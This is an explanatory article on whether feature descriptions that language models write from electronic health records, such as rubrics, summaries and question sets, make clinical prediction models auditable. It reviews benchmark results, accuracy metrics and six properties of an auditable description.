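# Auditing the feature descriptions that language models write for clinical prediction models

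## Patient records, prediction models and the people who check them

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, will develop one, or will have some other event, such as a transfer to intensive care. Hospitals run these models on data from electronic health records. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US acute care hospitals had predictive AI in their record system in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. The most common use was to predict how inpatients would fare.

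Usually the prediction model works directly on codes and numbers from the record. A newer arrangement adds a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to read and write prose. The language model first writes a short text about the patient or fills in a form, and a second, statistical model then computes the risk from that text. The text is the *description* and the second model is the *predictor*.

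People can read a description, which suggests that they can also check it. Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, list "being easy to audit" among the advantages of their version. Their experiments measure predictive performance, however, and the paper supports the auditing claim only with two worked examples.

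### What a record holds

The US government's explainer *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits* defines an electronic health record as "a digital version of a patient's paper chart". A federal glossary entry, *Electronic health record (EHR)*, lists its contents: demographics, progress notes, health problems, medications, vital signs, immunizations, laboratory results, diagnoses, treatments, allergies and radiology images.

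Much of a patient record is structured. A diagnosis, a procedure or a drug order is a code from a fixed list, and a laboratory result is a code with a number and a unit. Entries also have timestamps, which matter a great deal for prediction. A model that forecasts tomorrow's blood sodium may use only what is in the record today, because even one later entry can reveal the answer.

The notes are free text, and there are a lot of them. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes available to emergency physicians in one large health system. In 2006, the year its electronic record system went live, the median patient arrived with 5 notes and 1,735 words. By 2022 the median patient had 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one in five patients had a chart longer than *Moby Dick*.

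Most experiments on descriptions use smaller, tidier records. EHRSHOT, a public benchmark from Stanford, covers 6,739 patients and 15 prediction tasks. It contains about 41.6 million coded events, or some 6,200 per patient, but no clinical notes.

### From record to risk score

Two kinds of predictor recur throughout this field. *Logistic regression* multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a probability:

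p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here the x's are the inputs and the b's are the weights, learned from past patients. A person can read such a model line by line if its inputs have names. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) built a linear model of brain injury in children from five yes/no questions about the emergency notes. Loss of consciousness has a weight of 1.58 and a normal gait has a weight of −0.22. In a logistic regression, a weight of 1.58 multiplies the odds of injury by e^1.58, or about 4.9.

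*Boosted trees* are the other kind. A decision tree sorts patients through a series of splits, such as whether the last sodium was below 134 or whether the patient takes a diuretic. Boosting adds up many small trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. The usual inputs are counts of codes over several time windows. The sum of hundreds of trees is much harder to understand than a single split, which is easy to read.

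Neither kind can read a chart in its original form. *Text serialization* converts the coded record to plain text. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2025) uses one line per code, such as "Systolic blood pressure (mmHg): 148". Text transfers between hospitals better than codes do. For example, an older model with a fixed vocabulary of Stanford codes could match only 16% of the codes in the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort.

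Serialization also loses information. To save space, Hegselmann and colleagues keep only the latest occurrence of each code, so a sodium level that fell from 138 to 134 to 131 appears only as 131.

A neural network then converts the text into an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Similar texts get similar lists. A logistic regression puts a weight on each number, but no single number has a stated meaning, so a reader cannot interpret the weights.

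### How to read the accuracy figures

Nearly every study reports two measures, AUROC and AUPRC. Suppose a model ranks ten patients from highest risk to lowest, and the two who later have the event are first and fourth.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random patient with the event ranks above a random patient without it. Two patients with the event and eight without it make 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. The patient in first place ranks above all eight patients without the event, and the patient in fourth place ranks above six of them, which makes 14 of 16, or 0.875. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

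AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model concentrates true cases near the top of its ranked list. A common way to compute it is to take the precision (the share of true cases so far) at each true case and average the results. With true cases in first and fourth place, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average is 0.75. The chance baseline for AUPRC is the prevalence of the event, which is 0.2 in this example.

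If the example had ten times as many healthy patients, with their scores spread as before, the model would rank patients just as well and AUROC would stay at 0.875. But 20 healthy patients would now score above the second true case, so precision at that case would drop to 2 of 22 and AUPRC would fall to 0.55.

With ten training patients per class, Demirel and colleagues' free-form patient summaries reach an average AUPRC of 0.170 on new diagnoses and 0.680 on laboratory results. The first figure is better than it looks, because guessing would score only about 0.06 on those six diagnoses (pancreatic cancer, for example, occurs in 56 of 2,220 test patients). Guessing would score 0.50 on the laboratory tasks, because the researchers cut the test sets down to equal numbers of cases with and without the event. In the full benchmark, high potassium occurs in about 1.5% of test cases, so an AUPRC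 from the balanced set doesn't show how many false alarms a ward would get.

Specialists disagree about which measure to prefer. *Deep Learning for Epidemiologists* (2022) recommends AUPRC as particularly useful when outcomes are rare. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and mixes the quality of the ranking with the prevalence of the outcome. They recommend AUROC, but never by itself. Dividing every probability from a good cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged but make every woman with a malignant tumour appear safe. A model therefore also needs *calibration*: among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the event.

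### The chain from record to decision

Demirel and colleagues illustrate each step with a synthetic case. A 72-year-old woman has had three sodium readings in 24 days, each lower than the last. Twelve days ago she started a thiazide diuretic, a drug that can lower sodium. The task is to predict whether her next sodium result will be abnormal. The language model fills in a *rubric*, a form that is the same for every patient in the task.

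| Step | In the sodium case | What a person can see |
|---|---|---|
| Record | All her visits, results and prescriptions | Everything, given enough time |
| Serialized text | The same entries as lines of text, up to a length limit | Everything that survived the cut |
| Description | Sodium 138, 134, 131; hydrochlorothiazide 25 mg daily; creatinine 0.9 | All of it, in under a minute |
| Input to the predictor | An embedding of the description, or a table of named features | The table, but not the embedding |
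| Predictor | Logistic regression or boosted trees | Weights that mean something only if the inputs do |
| Score | A probability of an abnormal result | One number, testable only over many patients |
| Decision | Repeat the test, change the drug, or wait | The rule, if the hospital wrote one down |

For the fourth row, Demirel and colleagues test several versions of the pipeline, and most convert the readable description back into an embedding before the logistic regression. A reader can confirm that the form lists 131 for the last sodium but can't see how that entry affected the score. Their tabular version avoids this by converting the form into between 147 and 450 named features, depending on the task. Those features are readable in principle, but 450 of them in a boosted-tree model are much harder to check than five yes/no questions.

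The last row depends on the choice of threshold and the capacity to act, as well as on the model. Van Calster and colleagues describe a tool for ovarian tumours with a usual threshold of 10%, above which the patient gets the more extensive operation. This threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each cancer treated properly. Clinicians whom the developers consulted would have set it anywhere from 5% to 40%. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) adds capacity, since a correct score does not help patients if the clinic they need has no free appointments. Descriptions of the patient are not relevant to either the choice of threshold or the clinic's capacity.

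### Four kinds of checker

The developer has the most material: the training records, the outcomes, and the freedom to change the model and rerun it. Feng and colleagues, working with a team of one emergency paediatrician, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists, went through four rounds on the brain injury model. The first round gave an AUROC of 0.92, which surprised the team. They then read the questions the model relied on. One was about a "brain bleed", which doctors typically learn of only from a scan. Many of the children had come from other hospitals already diagnosed, so the team removed those cases.

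Reading the questions revealed that fault but not the next big one. By the third round every question looked clinically sensible, and the team discovered the problem only when they split the results by site and found an AUROC of 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other.

A hospital's assurance team usually judges a model that somebody else built; Chang and colleagues found that 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI used models from the vendor of their record system. The team needs evidence about its own patients and workflow. At Stanford Health Care, clinicians, data scientists, IT staff, financial analysts and ethicists assess every AI system proposed for deployment. They simulate the workflow, project the costs and interview the people affected. One of their standard questions is whether the methods are "transparent and auditable". Of the first six systems they assessed, two moved on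 to planning and implementation.

Checking is less consistent elsewhere. Among US hospitals that use predictive AI, 82% told Chang and colleagues that they evaluate at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, but only 57% check all or most of their models for bias.

The regulator works from a file that the manufacturer assembles, so it needs documents that hold for every future patient, not just one. It has months to reach a decision. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, has described a draft agreement between the US Food and Drug Administration and industry. Under it, the agency would decide on a 510(k) notification (the route for devices that resemble one already on the market) in 128 days on average, falling to 112 by fiscal 2032. The figure for the more demanding premarket approval is 285 days. These are calendar days, and reviewers spend only part of that time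 reading.

The clinician instead needs to know whether the score is right about *this* patient, now. Emergency clinicians have almost no time to find out. In *Benchmarking Emergency Physician EHR Time per Encounter*, Iscoe, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) used computer logs from 35,187 emergency visits to find that the attending physician spent a median of 1.05 minutes reviewing the record. The logs miss some work on the department's overview screen and everything that junior staff read, so the true figure for the whole team is higher, but it is still small compared with the time a careful review takes. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians reviewing complex cases at their own pace took an average of 24 minutes per chart.

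Outpatient doctors have more time for chart review. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* reports 1.1 hours of it per eight hours of scheduled appointments. Li, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity*, report a median of ten visits a day. Together, these figures give six or seven minutes of chart review per visit.

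Interruptions get far less attention. In a Singapore study, *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, physicians took less than two seconds to dismiss 57% of the alerts they saw. Those were simple pop-ups, and a description might hold attention longer. But where the description appears also matters. Clinicians interviewed for *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system* wanted to look at the patient's data themselves but had to close the alert to do so.

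At 250 words a minute, a physician would need almost four hours to read the median emergency chart that Patterson and colleagues measured. The physician can read a 250-word description in the one minute available, but can't also compare it with the chart in that time unless something points to the right entries.

A readable middle step makes only part of the chain checkable. In the sodium case, a doctor could open the laboratory results and confirm the 131, but that would not reveal a fourth reading that the language model had left out, or whether the predictor had given the sodium any weight.

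## How language models turn records into rubrics, summaries and questions

A predictor can use only what the description contains, so the choice of content limits both the prediction and what anyone can check about it. In Demirel and colleagues' pipeline, a language model makes that choice by reading a small sample of patient records and writing the rubric for the prediction task.

### Writing the rubric

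The sample is small because GPT-5 mini, the model that writes the rubric, has to read all of it in one prompt of at most 272,000 tokens (word pieces). A serialized record averages about 6,000 tokens, so 40 records nearly fill the prompt.

Most tasks have at least 2,000 training examples. To choose 40 that represent them, the researchers separate the patients who had the outcome from those who didn't and compute an embedding of each record. They then use k-means clustering, which groups nearby points around a set number of centres, to form 20 clusters in each group. They take the record closest to each centre, which gives 20 positive and 20 negative patients. The sample is unlikely to include an unusual presentation unless enough patients share it to form a cluster.

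The model receives all 40 records and their outcomes in one prompt, with instructions to design a rubric made up of named fields. The fields should separate the two outcome groups, but the model should also draw on medical knowledge so that the rubric also applies to people outside these 40. The fields must follow a fixed order, contain only facts and stay short.

The rubric for low blood sodium (hyponatremia) has about 20 headings. The first clinical headings cover kidney disease, dialysis, earlier low sodium and active cancer. The next fields list the last three sodium readings, newest first, each with its date, specimen and setting, and the lowest reading of the past 90 days. Further fields cover urine tests, kidney function, drugs from the past 14 days that can affect sodium, and intravenous fluids from the past 72 hours. If the record has nothing for a field, the entry is "NA". The rules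 at the end forbid interpretation, risk assessment and prediction.

The rubric for new hypertension is much looser. It requires the mean, standard deviation and slope of blood pressure over several time windows, and a rating of each group of risk factors as major, moderate or minor, with a level of confidence. It doesn't include a final prediction, but a doctor can't look up a rating like "moderate" in a chart and would have to repeat the judgement to check it.

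### Filling it in

The simplest way to fill in the rubric is to give GPT-5 mini the rubric and one patient's record, and tell it to complete every field from that record alone. It answers in short phrases and is told to write "No data" where the record lacks the information. This takes one model call per patient.

The second way needs no language model once the system is running. The researchers give a larger model, GPT-5.2, the rubric and 40 pairs of records and filled rubrics, and it writes a Python script that finds the same entries by matching patterns in the text. The same record always produces the same filled rubric. A hospital would pay once for the script instead of once per patient, and could run it on an ordinary processor. Programmers can also read the script and test it on thousands of records, but any fault will recur for every patient whose record triggers it.

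A second script, also written by GPT-5.2, converts the filled rubric into table columns. The tables for most tasks have 200 to 250 columns. About 72% of the columns are yes/no, partly because nearly every field gets an extra column that marks missing data. The hyponatremia table has columns for a recent sodium of 134 or below, for previously documented hyponatremia and for the number of thiazide drugs. According to Demirel and colleagues, the first two are among the columns that most influence the prediction.

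The instructions for this second script require that it never stop because of bad input and that it write 0.0 where something goes wrong. This should worry an auditor. A simple range check would catch a sodium of 0.0, which is impossible in a living patient, but would miss a 0.0 in a yes/no column because it looks exactly like an ordinary "no".

### The patient summary

The free-form patient summary has no shared rubric. GPT-5 mini reads one record and writes under six headings: a snapshot of the patient, risk factors, protective factors, unknowns, a weighing of the evidence and an "overall risk impression". In a synthetic example for heart attack, the patient is a 27-year-old man with a congenital anomaly of a coronary artery. The summary lists his normal weight and glucose as points in his favour, then concludes that his risk is elevated.

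The second model therefore receives the first model's interpretation along with the facts. To find out how much the interpretation matters, the researchers tested two versions of the summary without it. For one, GPT-5 mini deletes every phrase about risk, cause or likelihood from the finished summary, and the whole section that weighs the evidence. For example, "Hyperglycemia (glucose 202 mg/dL) indicating diabetes" would become "Hyperglycemia (glucose 202 mg/dL)". The other version, labelled "basic", is a plainer summary.

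When all training labels are used, the opinion adds almost nothing. The average AUPRC over 15 tasks is 0.452 for the full summary, 0.451 for the edited one and 0.431 for the basic one. With ten labelled patients per class, the effect depends on the task. For low platelets, the AUROC is 0.771 with the full summary, 0.718 with the edited one and 0.608 with the basic one. For pancreatic cancer, it is higher with the edited summary (0.878) than with the full one (0.843).

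The edited version still reflects some of GPT-5 mini's judgement. The model had been told the task when it selected those facts, and deleting its commentary doesn't restore the facts it left out.

### One patient in three forms

The 72-year-old woman with falling sodium shows what each form keeps.

| Form | Sodium | Thiazide diuretic |
|---|---|---|
| Serialized record | 138, 134 and 131, each under its own visit among unrelated results | Hydrochlorothiazide 25 mg in a list of medications |
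| Patient summary | One trend: a fall from 138 to 134 to 131 over 24 days | A risk factor that the model can tie to the trend |
| Filled rubric | Three dated lines, newest first: 131, 134, 138 mmol/L | One line among the drugs that affect sodium, with class and dose |

The summary is the easiest to read, but it gives a span of 24 days, while the first and last readings in the record are 19 days apart. The 24 days may run to the day of the prediction. A reader can't check this from the summary alone and would need the dates in the filled rubric to calculate the time between readings.

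Her sodium had already dropped from 138 to 134 before she started the thiazide, so the drug cannot explain the first part of the fall. The rubric has a slot for the last date of each drug but not the first, so it has no fixed place to record that the fall began before she started the drug.

The patient also has heart failure. Demirel and colleagues name heart failure as a cause of recurrent low sodium, but their hyponatremia rubric has no field for it. The predictor could receive this information only through related entries, such as oedema. A reviewer could check every line of her filled rubric against the chart, find each one correct, and still miss the gap. To find it, someone has to review the rubric itself. That is possible with a shared rubric because each task has only one, whereas free-form summaries can leave out something different for each patient.

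### Results on EHRSHOT

Demirel and colleagues tested all of these forms on the 15 EHRSHOT tasks. Three tasks are operational: transfer to intensive care, a stay of more than seven days, and readmission within 30 days. Six concern whether the patient will receive a certain new diagnosis within a year, five concern the next laboratory result, and one concerns the next chest X-ray.

The logistic regression takes embeddings of the text forms as input, and the boosted trees take the table. One comparison model is CLMBR-T, a clinical foundation model, which is a large network that learns general patterns before it is trained for a particular task. CLMBR-T learned to predict the next code in the records of 2.57 million patients from the same population as the benchmark.

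The table gives the average AUROC with all training labels.

| Input to the predictor | All 15 tasks | Operational | New diagnoses | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of codes | 0.689 | 0.741 | 0.754 | 0.595 |
| CLMBR-T | 0.725 | 0.818 | 0.697 | 0.727 |
| Serialized record | 0.699 | 0.775 | 0.709 | 0.657 |
| Patient summary | 0.772 | 0.802 | 0.770 | 0.789 |
| Rubric, filled by the language model | 0.763 | 0.786 | 0.756 | 0.791 |
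| Rubric, filled by script | 0.756 | 0.790 | 0.752 | 0.776 |
| Rubric, as a table | 0.751 | 0.756 | 0.742 | 0.799 |

The descriptions clearly improve on the serialized record, although the only information they add is the language model's medical knowledge. They are also much shorter, at about 850 tokens for a summary and 1,280 for a filled rubric. The largest gains are on laboratory results, where the relevant readings are scattered through the record.

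The summary and the rubric are too close to rank. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, and the rubric is slightly ahead on AUPRC (0.459 against 0.452). With ten labelled patients per class, the summary has a real lead, 0.701 against 0.649. This may be because the language model has already weighed the evidence in the summary, which leaves the predictor less to learn. The rubric's 0.649 also slightly overstates how well it does with so few labels, since the model that wrote it had seen the outcomes of 40 patients. GPT-5 mini reaches 0.644 with no task-specific training when it reads the serialized record and answers yes or no ten times.

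CLMBR-T still performs best on the operational tasks, and its lead is larger in AUPRC than in AUROC. Its average AUPRC is 0.425, against about 0.34 for the summary and the rubric. Demirel and colleagues suggest that training on millions of patient timelines exposes a model to many admissions, transfers and discharges, and that a rubric captures such patterns less well.

Traditional counts of codes also compare better with the rubric and summary on new diagnoses than the overall average suggests. Their AUROC on new diagnoses is 0.754, about the same as the rubric's. On pancreatic cancer they reach 0.933, against 0.909 for the summary and 0.874 for the rubric. Some of the diagnosis results are very uncertain. For example, only 21 test cases have celiac disease, and the rubric's AUROC of 0.663 for it has an interval from 0.505 to 0.814.

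Several further experiments each vary one part of the pipeline. When GPT-5 mini wrote the rubric without seeing any patients, the average AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.763 to 0.751. Most of the rubric's value on this measure therefore comes from general medical knowledge, and the 40 patients add a little. AUPRC fell more, from 0.459 to 0.428.

In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers also tried a generic summary, which the language model wrote without being given the prediction task. It scored 0.738 with all labels, compared with 0.772 for the summary written with the task given. The task evidently affects what the model includes, so a summary that works well for one prediction may leave out information needed for another.

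The choice of embedding model matters a lot for serialized records and very little for summaries. Across four embedding models, average AUPRC ranged from 0.310 to 0.391 for the serialized record, 0.417 to 0.459 for the rubric, and 0.445 to 0.452 for the summary. This is good evidence that much of the improvement in AUPRC comes from rewriting the record.

The script is slightly less accurate than the language model, scoring 0.756 against 0.763. The table loses slightly more accuracy on average but is the best form for laboratory results. It is also the only form the researchers ran on the full benchmark, where processing each extra patient costs nothing. Its average AUROC there was 0.770. On the laboratory tasks, its AUPRC was 0.772 in the balanced test sets but 0.324 in the full ones, where abnormal results are much rarer.

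The researchers acknowledge that all their results come from one benchmark, which contains no clinical notes or images. Each task has one rubric, based on one sample of 40 patients, and they leave it to later work to revise a rubric after experts review it or it fails on some patients. They also say that the language model's output may vary between runs when the model fills in the rubric itself.

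### Questions instead of a form

Other designs start from notes, and most replace the rubric with a list of questions. In *CHiLL*, McInerney, Young and colleagues (2023) had experts write the questions. A language model answers them for each patient, with no examples to learn from, and the answers become the inputs to a simple linear model. The researchers tested this on standard tasks such as predicting 30-day readmission, using MIMIC, a public collection of hospital records from Boston. The linear models predicted about as well with the language model's answers as with reference features, and their weights matched clinical expectations.

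When experts write the questions, a clinician knows what every input is supposed to mean, but experts can only ask about what they already suspect. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) use the language model to look for the questions as well. Their method, BC-LLM, produces a *concept bottleneck model*, which makes predictions using only the answers to a few concept questions about the patient.

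To start the search, the language model extracts short phrases, such as "diabetes", from every note. It then drafts a first set of questions from the most predictive phrases. Next, the program drops one question and uses a random subset of the patients (half, for example) to find phrases that predict the outcome beyond what the remaining questions explain. The language model uses these phrases to suggest replacements for the dropped question. If chronic kidney disease and acute kidney injury both rank high, it might suggest asking whether the patient has a history of kidney disease. The language model then answers the candidate questions for every patient.

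The patients who played no part in the suggestion decide whether it goes through. In the simplest version, the program accepts the new question with probability

α = min(1, p(outcomes | new set) / p(outcomes | old set))

where both probabilities refer to the outcomes of those remaining patients. A question that makes their outcomes more probable always gets in. One that makes them half as probable gets in half the time, which keeps the search from getting stuck on its early choices. The program goes through the whole set five times in the paper's experiments. It keeps every set along the way and averages their predictions, so a user can also see which questions turn up again and again and which come and go.

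Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the search settles on the most predictive questions even if the language model makes poor suggestions. The proof does not address whether the language model answers those questions accurately. If it often misreads notes about drug use, the search will still favour the questions whose answers predict best, including the mistaken answers.

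BC-LLM's developers tested the method at a hospital that already had a model for readmission after heart failure, built from laboratory values and similar data. BC-LLM used data from 1,000 patients to learn four questions about the notes, which were added to the model. Among 500 other patients, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.64, but the interval ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so the gain could be due to chance. Four clinicians rated the relevance of the questions at 2.5 out of 3 on average, and gave 2.1 or less to the inputs of the competing models. They liked that some questions concerned things the hospital could change, such as whether the patient had a follow-up appointment. The same group later built HACHI, which produced the five-question brain injury model and includes clinicians in the search.

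A few yes/no questions are easy to review but can't capture much of a patient's history. *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) uses 50 questions with free-text answers to predict death in intensive care. A language model reads 1,000 admission notes, half from patients who died, and writes 20 questions for each note, scoring each question's importance from 0 to 1. This produces 20,000 questions, many of them near-duplicates.

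To merge the duplicates, the program links any two questions that have identical wording or the same short label, such as "age". It groups linked questions into clusters, adds up the scores in each cluster, and takes one question from each of the 50 clusters with the highest totals. The language model answers all 50 questions for every patient. A smaller language model then learns to predict death from the questions and answers.

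Predictions from the answers are somewhat less accurate than predictions from the full notes. With one family of models, the best AUROC is 0.869 from the answers and 0.882 from the full notes; with another it is 0.860 and 0.889. This seems to contradict the EHRSHOT results, where descriptions beat the serialized record, but a difference in training may explain it. K and colleagues train a language model on the full notes, with about 7,000 examples, and such a model can learn what to look for. Demirel and colleagues leave the embedding model unchanged and train only a logistic regression on its embeddings. Better descriptions make up for a model's weakness at extracting information from the record, so they may add less when the model is already good at it.

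Many of the 50 questions are so broad that the answer is a small summary. Examples include "What medications was the patient on at the time of admission?" and a question about recent laboratory results. For a typical patient, 40% to 50% of the answers are "N/A". K and colleagues' claim that the ten top questions do nearly as well as all 50 is true for one of the models they tested (0.849 against 0.854) but not for the other (0.741 against 0.869).

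They acknowledge that a reader can see which information goes in but not how it affects the result. A hospital could remove a question about occupation, for instance, and be sure that the predictor never gets a direct answer to it, but it could not tell from the remaining 49 why a patient's risk was high.

### A chain of agents

The most automated design is SNOW, which Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*. It grew out of about a year's work by oncologists and data scientists at Stanford, who defined features for prostate cancer and extracted them by hand from biopsy reports. The reports were hard to process with fixed rules because some gave the share of a tissue sample that contained cancer, while others gave only a length, in centimetres or millimetres, which somebody had to divide by the length of the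 sample.

SNOW splits this work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions. The first reads notes and proposes features. The next extracts them from each patient's notes, and a validation agent compares a sample of the extracted values with the notes. It can accept a feature, drop it, send it back with better instructions or pass it to another agent for cleaning. It rechecks the features it sends back until it accepts or drops them. A final agent writes code for combined features, such as the highest value over several tissue samples.

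Wang and colleagues compared the sources of features by predicting whether 147 patients' cancer would return within five years. All models used logistic regression and started from the same basic data, such as age and blood tests.

| Features added to the basic data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.691 ± 0.079 |
| Language model, with the clinicians' feature list and instructions | 0.732 ± 0.051 |
| SNOW | 0.761 ± 0.046 |
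| Clinicians, by hand | 0.771 ± 0.036 |

They also tried 14 ways of turning the notes into word counts or embeddings, and none improved on the basic data. With so few patients, adding hundreds of unnamed numbers probably hurts more than it helps.

Wang and colleagues conclude that SNOW matches the clinicians, but the data are too limited for a precise comparison. Only 11 of the 147 patients had a recurrence, which leaves 11 × 136 = 1,496 pairs to rank. The gap of 0.010 between SNOW and the clinicians amounts to about 15 pairs, and one patient moving 15 places would account for it. The ± figures show how much the result changed when the researchers split the same 147 patients in 50 different ways, so they understate how much it might change with new patients. Oddly, SNOW on its own also did better than a language model given the clinicians' list, which may be noise too.

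### Whether the entries are correct

Measuring whether the entries in a description are correct requires comparing them with the record. A good AUROC is not enough, because a predictor can do well with inputs that are wrong 10% of the time, particularly if the errors are spread evenly over the patients. Errors that correlate with the outcome can even improve the predictor's performance.

Demirel and colleagues call their rubrics "easier to inspect, audit, and refine" than summaries, but they do not report comparing the filled fields with the records they came from. They also do not report how often the script and the language model fill a field the same way, although they had both versions for the same patients. K and colleagues say their format makes thorough inspection possible. They list invented answers among their limitations but do not count them.

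In a simulation that was part of the main experiments on BC-LLM, Feng and colleagues made up an outcome that depended on five known facts about the patients, such as smoking and unemployment, and checked whether the search found those five questions. With 400 notes, its predictions were as good as those of a model given the right questions from the start. The simulation tests whether BC-LLM finds the right questions, but it doesn't test how often the answers are correct. The clinicians' ratings don't measure that either, because they were about relevance.

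McInerney and colleagues had reference features to compare with the language model's answers, but their main comparison is between the predictions from each, which is indirect evidence about the answers. Wang and colleagues were best placed to check the answers, because they had a year's worth of values that experts had extracted by hand from the same patients' reports. Their results section compares only the predictions. In SNOW's validation step, one language model checks another's work, but the paper doesn't report how often the checker is right.

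*Pre-AF 13* (2026), a study of a risk score for atrial fibrillation, reports the accuracy of its entries separately from that of its predictions. A rule-based parser, not a language model, extracts the entries from discharge reports. For yes/no features, the average F1 score was 0.98, where F1 combines the share of "yes" entries that are correct with the share of true cases that the parser finds. The lowest score was 0.93, for heart failure. For numbers and measurements, average accuracy was 0.97. The parser always got age and sex right, but its accuracy for counts of extra heartbeats was 0.89.

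These results are good, and anyone who builds descriptions can use the method. But if each of a patient's 20 entries had a 97% chance of being correct and the errors were independent, about 46% of patients would have at least one wrong entry.

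## What auditability consists of, and how learned embeddings compare

People expect more from an auditable description than correct entries. Demirel and colleagues use "auditable" for rubrics that experts can inspect, for example for bias against a subgroup, and then improve. This combines several properties, and a description can have some without the others, so the table lists six separately.

| Property | What it means | Result that would show it is missing |
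|---|---|---|
| Readable | A clinician can tell what each statement says about the patient | Two clinicians read the same entry and describe different patients |
| Traceable | Each statement leads back to an entry in the record | Someone picks a statement and can't find its source |
| Accurate and complete | The statements match the record and leave out nothing relevant to the task | A comparison with the chart turns up a wrong entry or a missing fact |
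| Repeatable | The same record gives the same description | A second run gives different entries |
| Used by the predictor | The score depends on what the statements say | Someone changes a statement that should matter and the score stays the same |
| Correctable | Fixing a fault changes the faulty part and nothing else | The fault comes back after the fix, or unrelated entries change |

These tests need different materials. A clinician can judge readability from the description alone but needs the chart to judge accuracy, and the whole chart to judge completeness. Testing repeatability requires running the language model again. Testing whether the predictor uses a statement requires running the predictor on altered input, which a clinician usually can't do and a hospital can do only if the vendor allows it.

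A clinician can correct one patient's entry, or a developer can change the rubric. Changing the rubric alters every patient's description and usually means retraining the predictor.

### Auditable, explainable, interpretable, transparent

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, point out that ethicists, clinicians and computer scientists use "explainability" for several related ideas and often confuse it with transparency and interpretability. Under the definition they adopt, an AI tool lacks explainability when neither the patient nor the people providing treatment can understand why it reached its decision. A full account of the calculation isn't enough, because nobody could follow every step that a model with eight billion parameters takes, even if a programmer wrote them all out.

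Interpretability usually refers to the model itself. The five-question brain injury model that Feng and colleagues built is interpretable because a person can follow how the answers add up to the score. Transparency refers to disclosure. A developer can publish the training data, design and test results of a model that nobody can follow.

A system is auditable to the extent that someone can check particular claims about it and would find out if they were false. This doesn't always require an explanation. Feng and colleagues found the gap between their two campuses using only results split by site. A language model can also write a fluent explanation of a risk score that contains nothing an auditor can check.

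### The usual argument, premise by premise

The case for auditing a model through its descriptions runs roughly as follows:

1. People can read the description.
2. The description is true to the record.
3. The prediction rests on what the description says.
4. Reviewers notice when something is wrong.
5. So people can audit the model.

Any one of the four premises can fail while the other three hold.

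*People can read the description.* The hypertension rubric from Demirel and colleagues requires the count, mean, median, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the patient's systolic and diastolic blood pressure in each of three time windows, which makes 36 numbers. All of them could be correct, the predictor could use every one, and a programmer could catch errors with a short script. But a doctor reading the list would learn little about the patient and would be unlikely to spot a wrong standard deviation.

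*The description is true to the record.* In the synthetic sodium case, the filled rubric has "Prior hyponatremia No" just above sodium readings of 134 and 131, both below the usual lower limit of 135. Read plainly, the entry is false, but it comes under a heading for the problem list, so it may mean only that nobody had coded the diagnosis. A doctor would probably notice the contradiction, but most rubrics would go to the predictor without a doctor reading them.

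*The prediction depends on the content of the description.* Suppose every entry is right, but the predictor has mostly learned to count the fields that contain "NA". Patients with few tests tend to be healthier, so the predictor does reasonably well. A doctor who confirms each sodium reading has then checked entries that hardly affect the score.

*Reviewers notice when something is wrong.* The "brain bleed" question in the first version of Feng and colleagues' model was readable, the notes supported the answers, and the model relied on it. But the question revealed diagnoses that other hospitals had already made. The team discovered this when they investigated a surprisingly good result. A reviewer who saw only the question could easily have accepted it, since a brain bleed is obviously relevant to brain injury.

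The argument also leaves out repeatability and correction. If a language model would write a different description when run again, a review covers only the version that was read. Unless someone can correct the errors a reviewer finds, the review only records them. Even with all six properties, reading one patient's description can't show whether the prediction model is well calibrated.

### The six tests applied to embeddings

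An alternative to writing a description is to predict directly from an embedding of the record. Hegselmann and colleagues compare two such embeddings. CLMBR-T, the clinical foundation model, works on medical codes. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a general-purpose language model that turns text into embeddings, receives up to 8,192 tokens of the serialized record and an instruction that names the prediction task. Both models stay *frozen*, meaning they are not adjusted for the task, and a logistic regression learns to predict from their output.

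The two embeddings tied on EHRSHOT with an average AUROC of 0.769. Boosted trees on code counts did slightly better, at 0.777, and the two embeddings joined reached 0.788, though the intervals all overlap. These averages aren't directly comparable with those of Demirel and colleagues, because Hegselmann and colleagues used the full data and gave each of the four task groups equal weight.

Hegselmann and colleagues' count model performed well, and every input to it has a name, so a developer who wants named inputs doesn't always need a language model to write them. The model scored 0.841 on the laboratory tasks, while the count model in Demirel and colleagues' experiments scored 0.595. Smaller training sets may explain some of the difference, but Hegselmann and colleagues also gave their model the test results as well as the number of times each code appeared. The boosted trees that combine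 the counts are still hard to follow.

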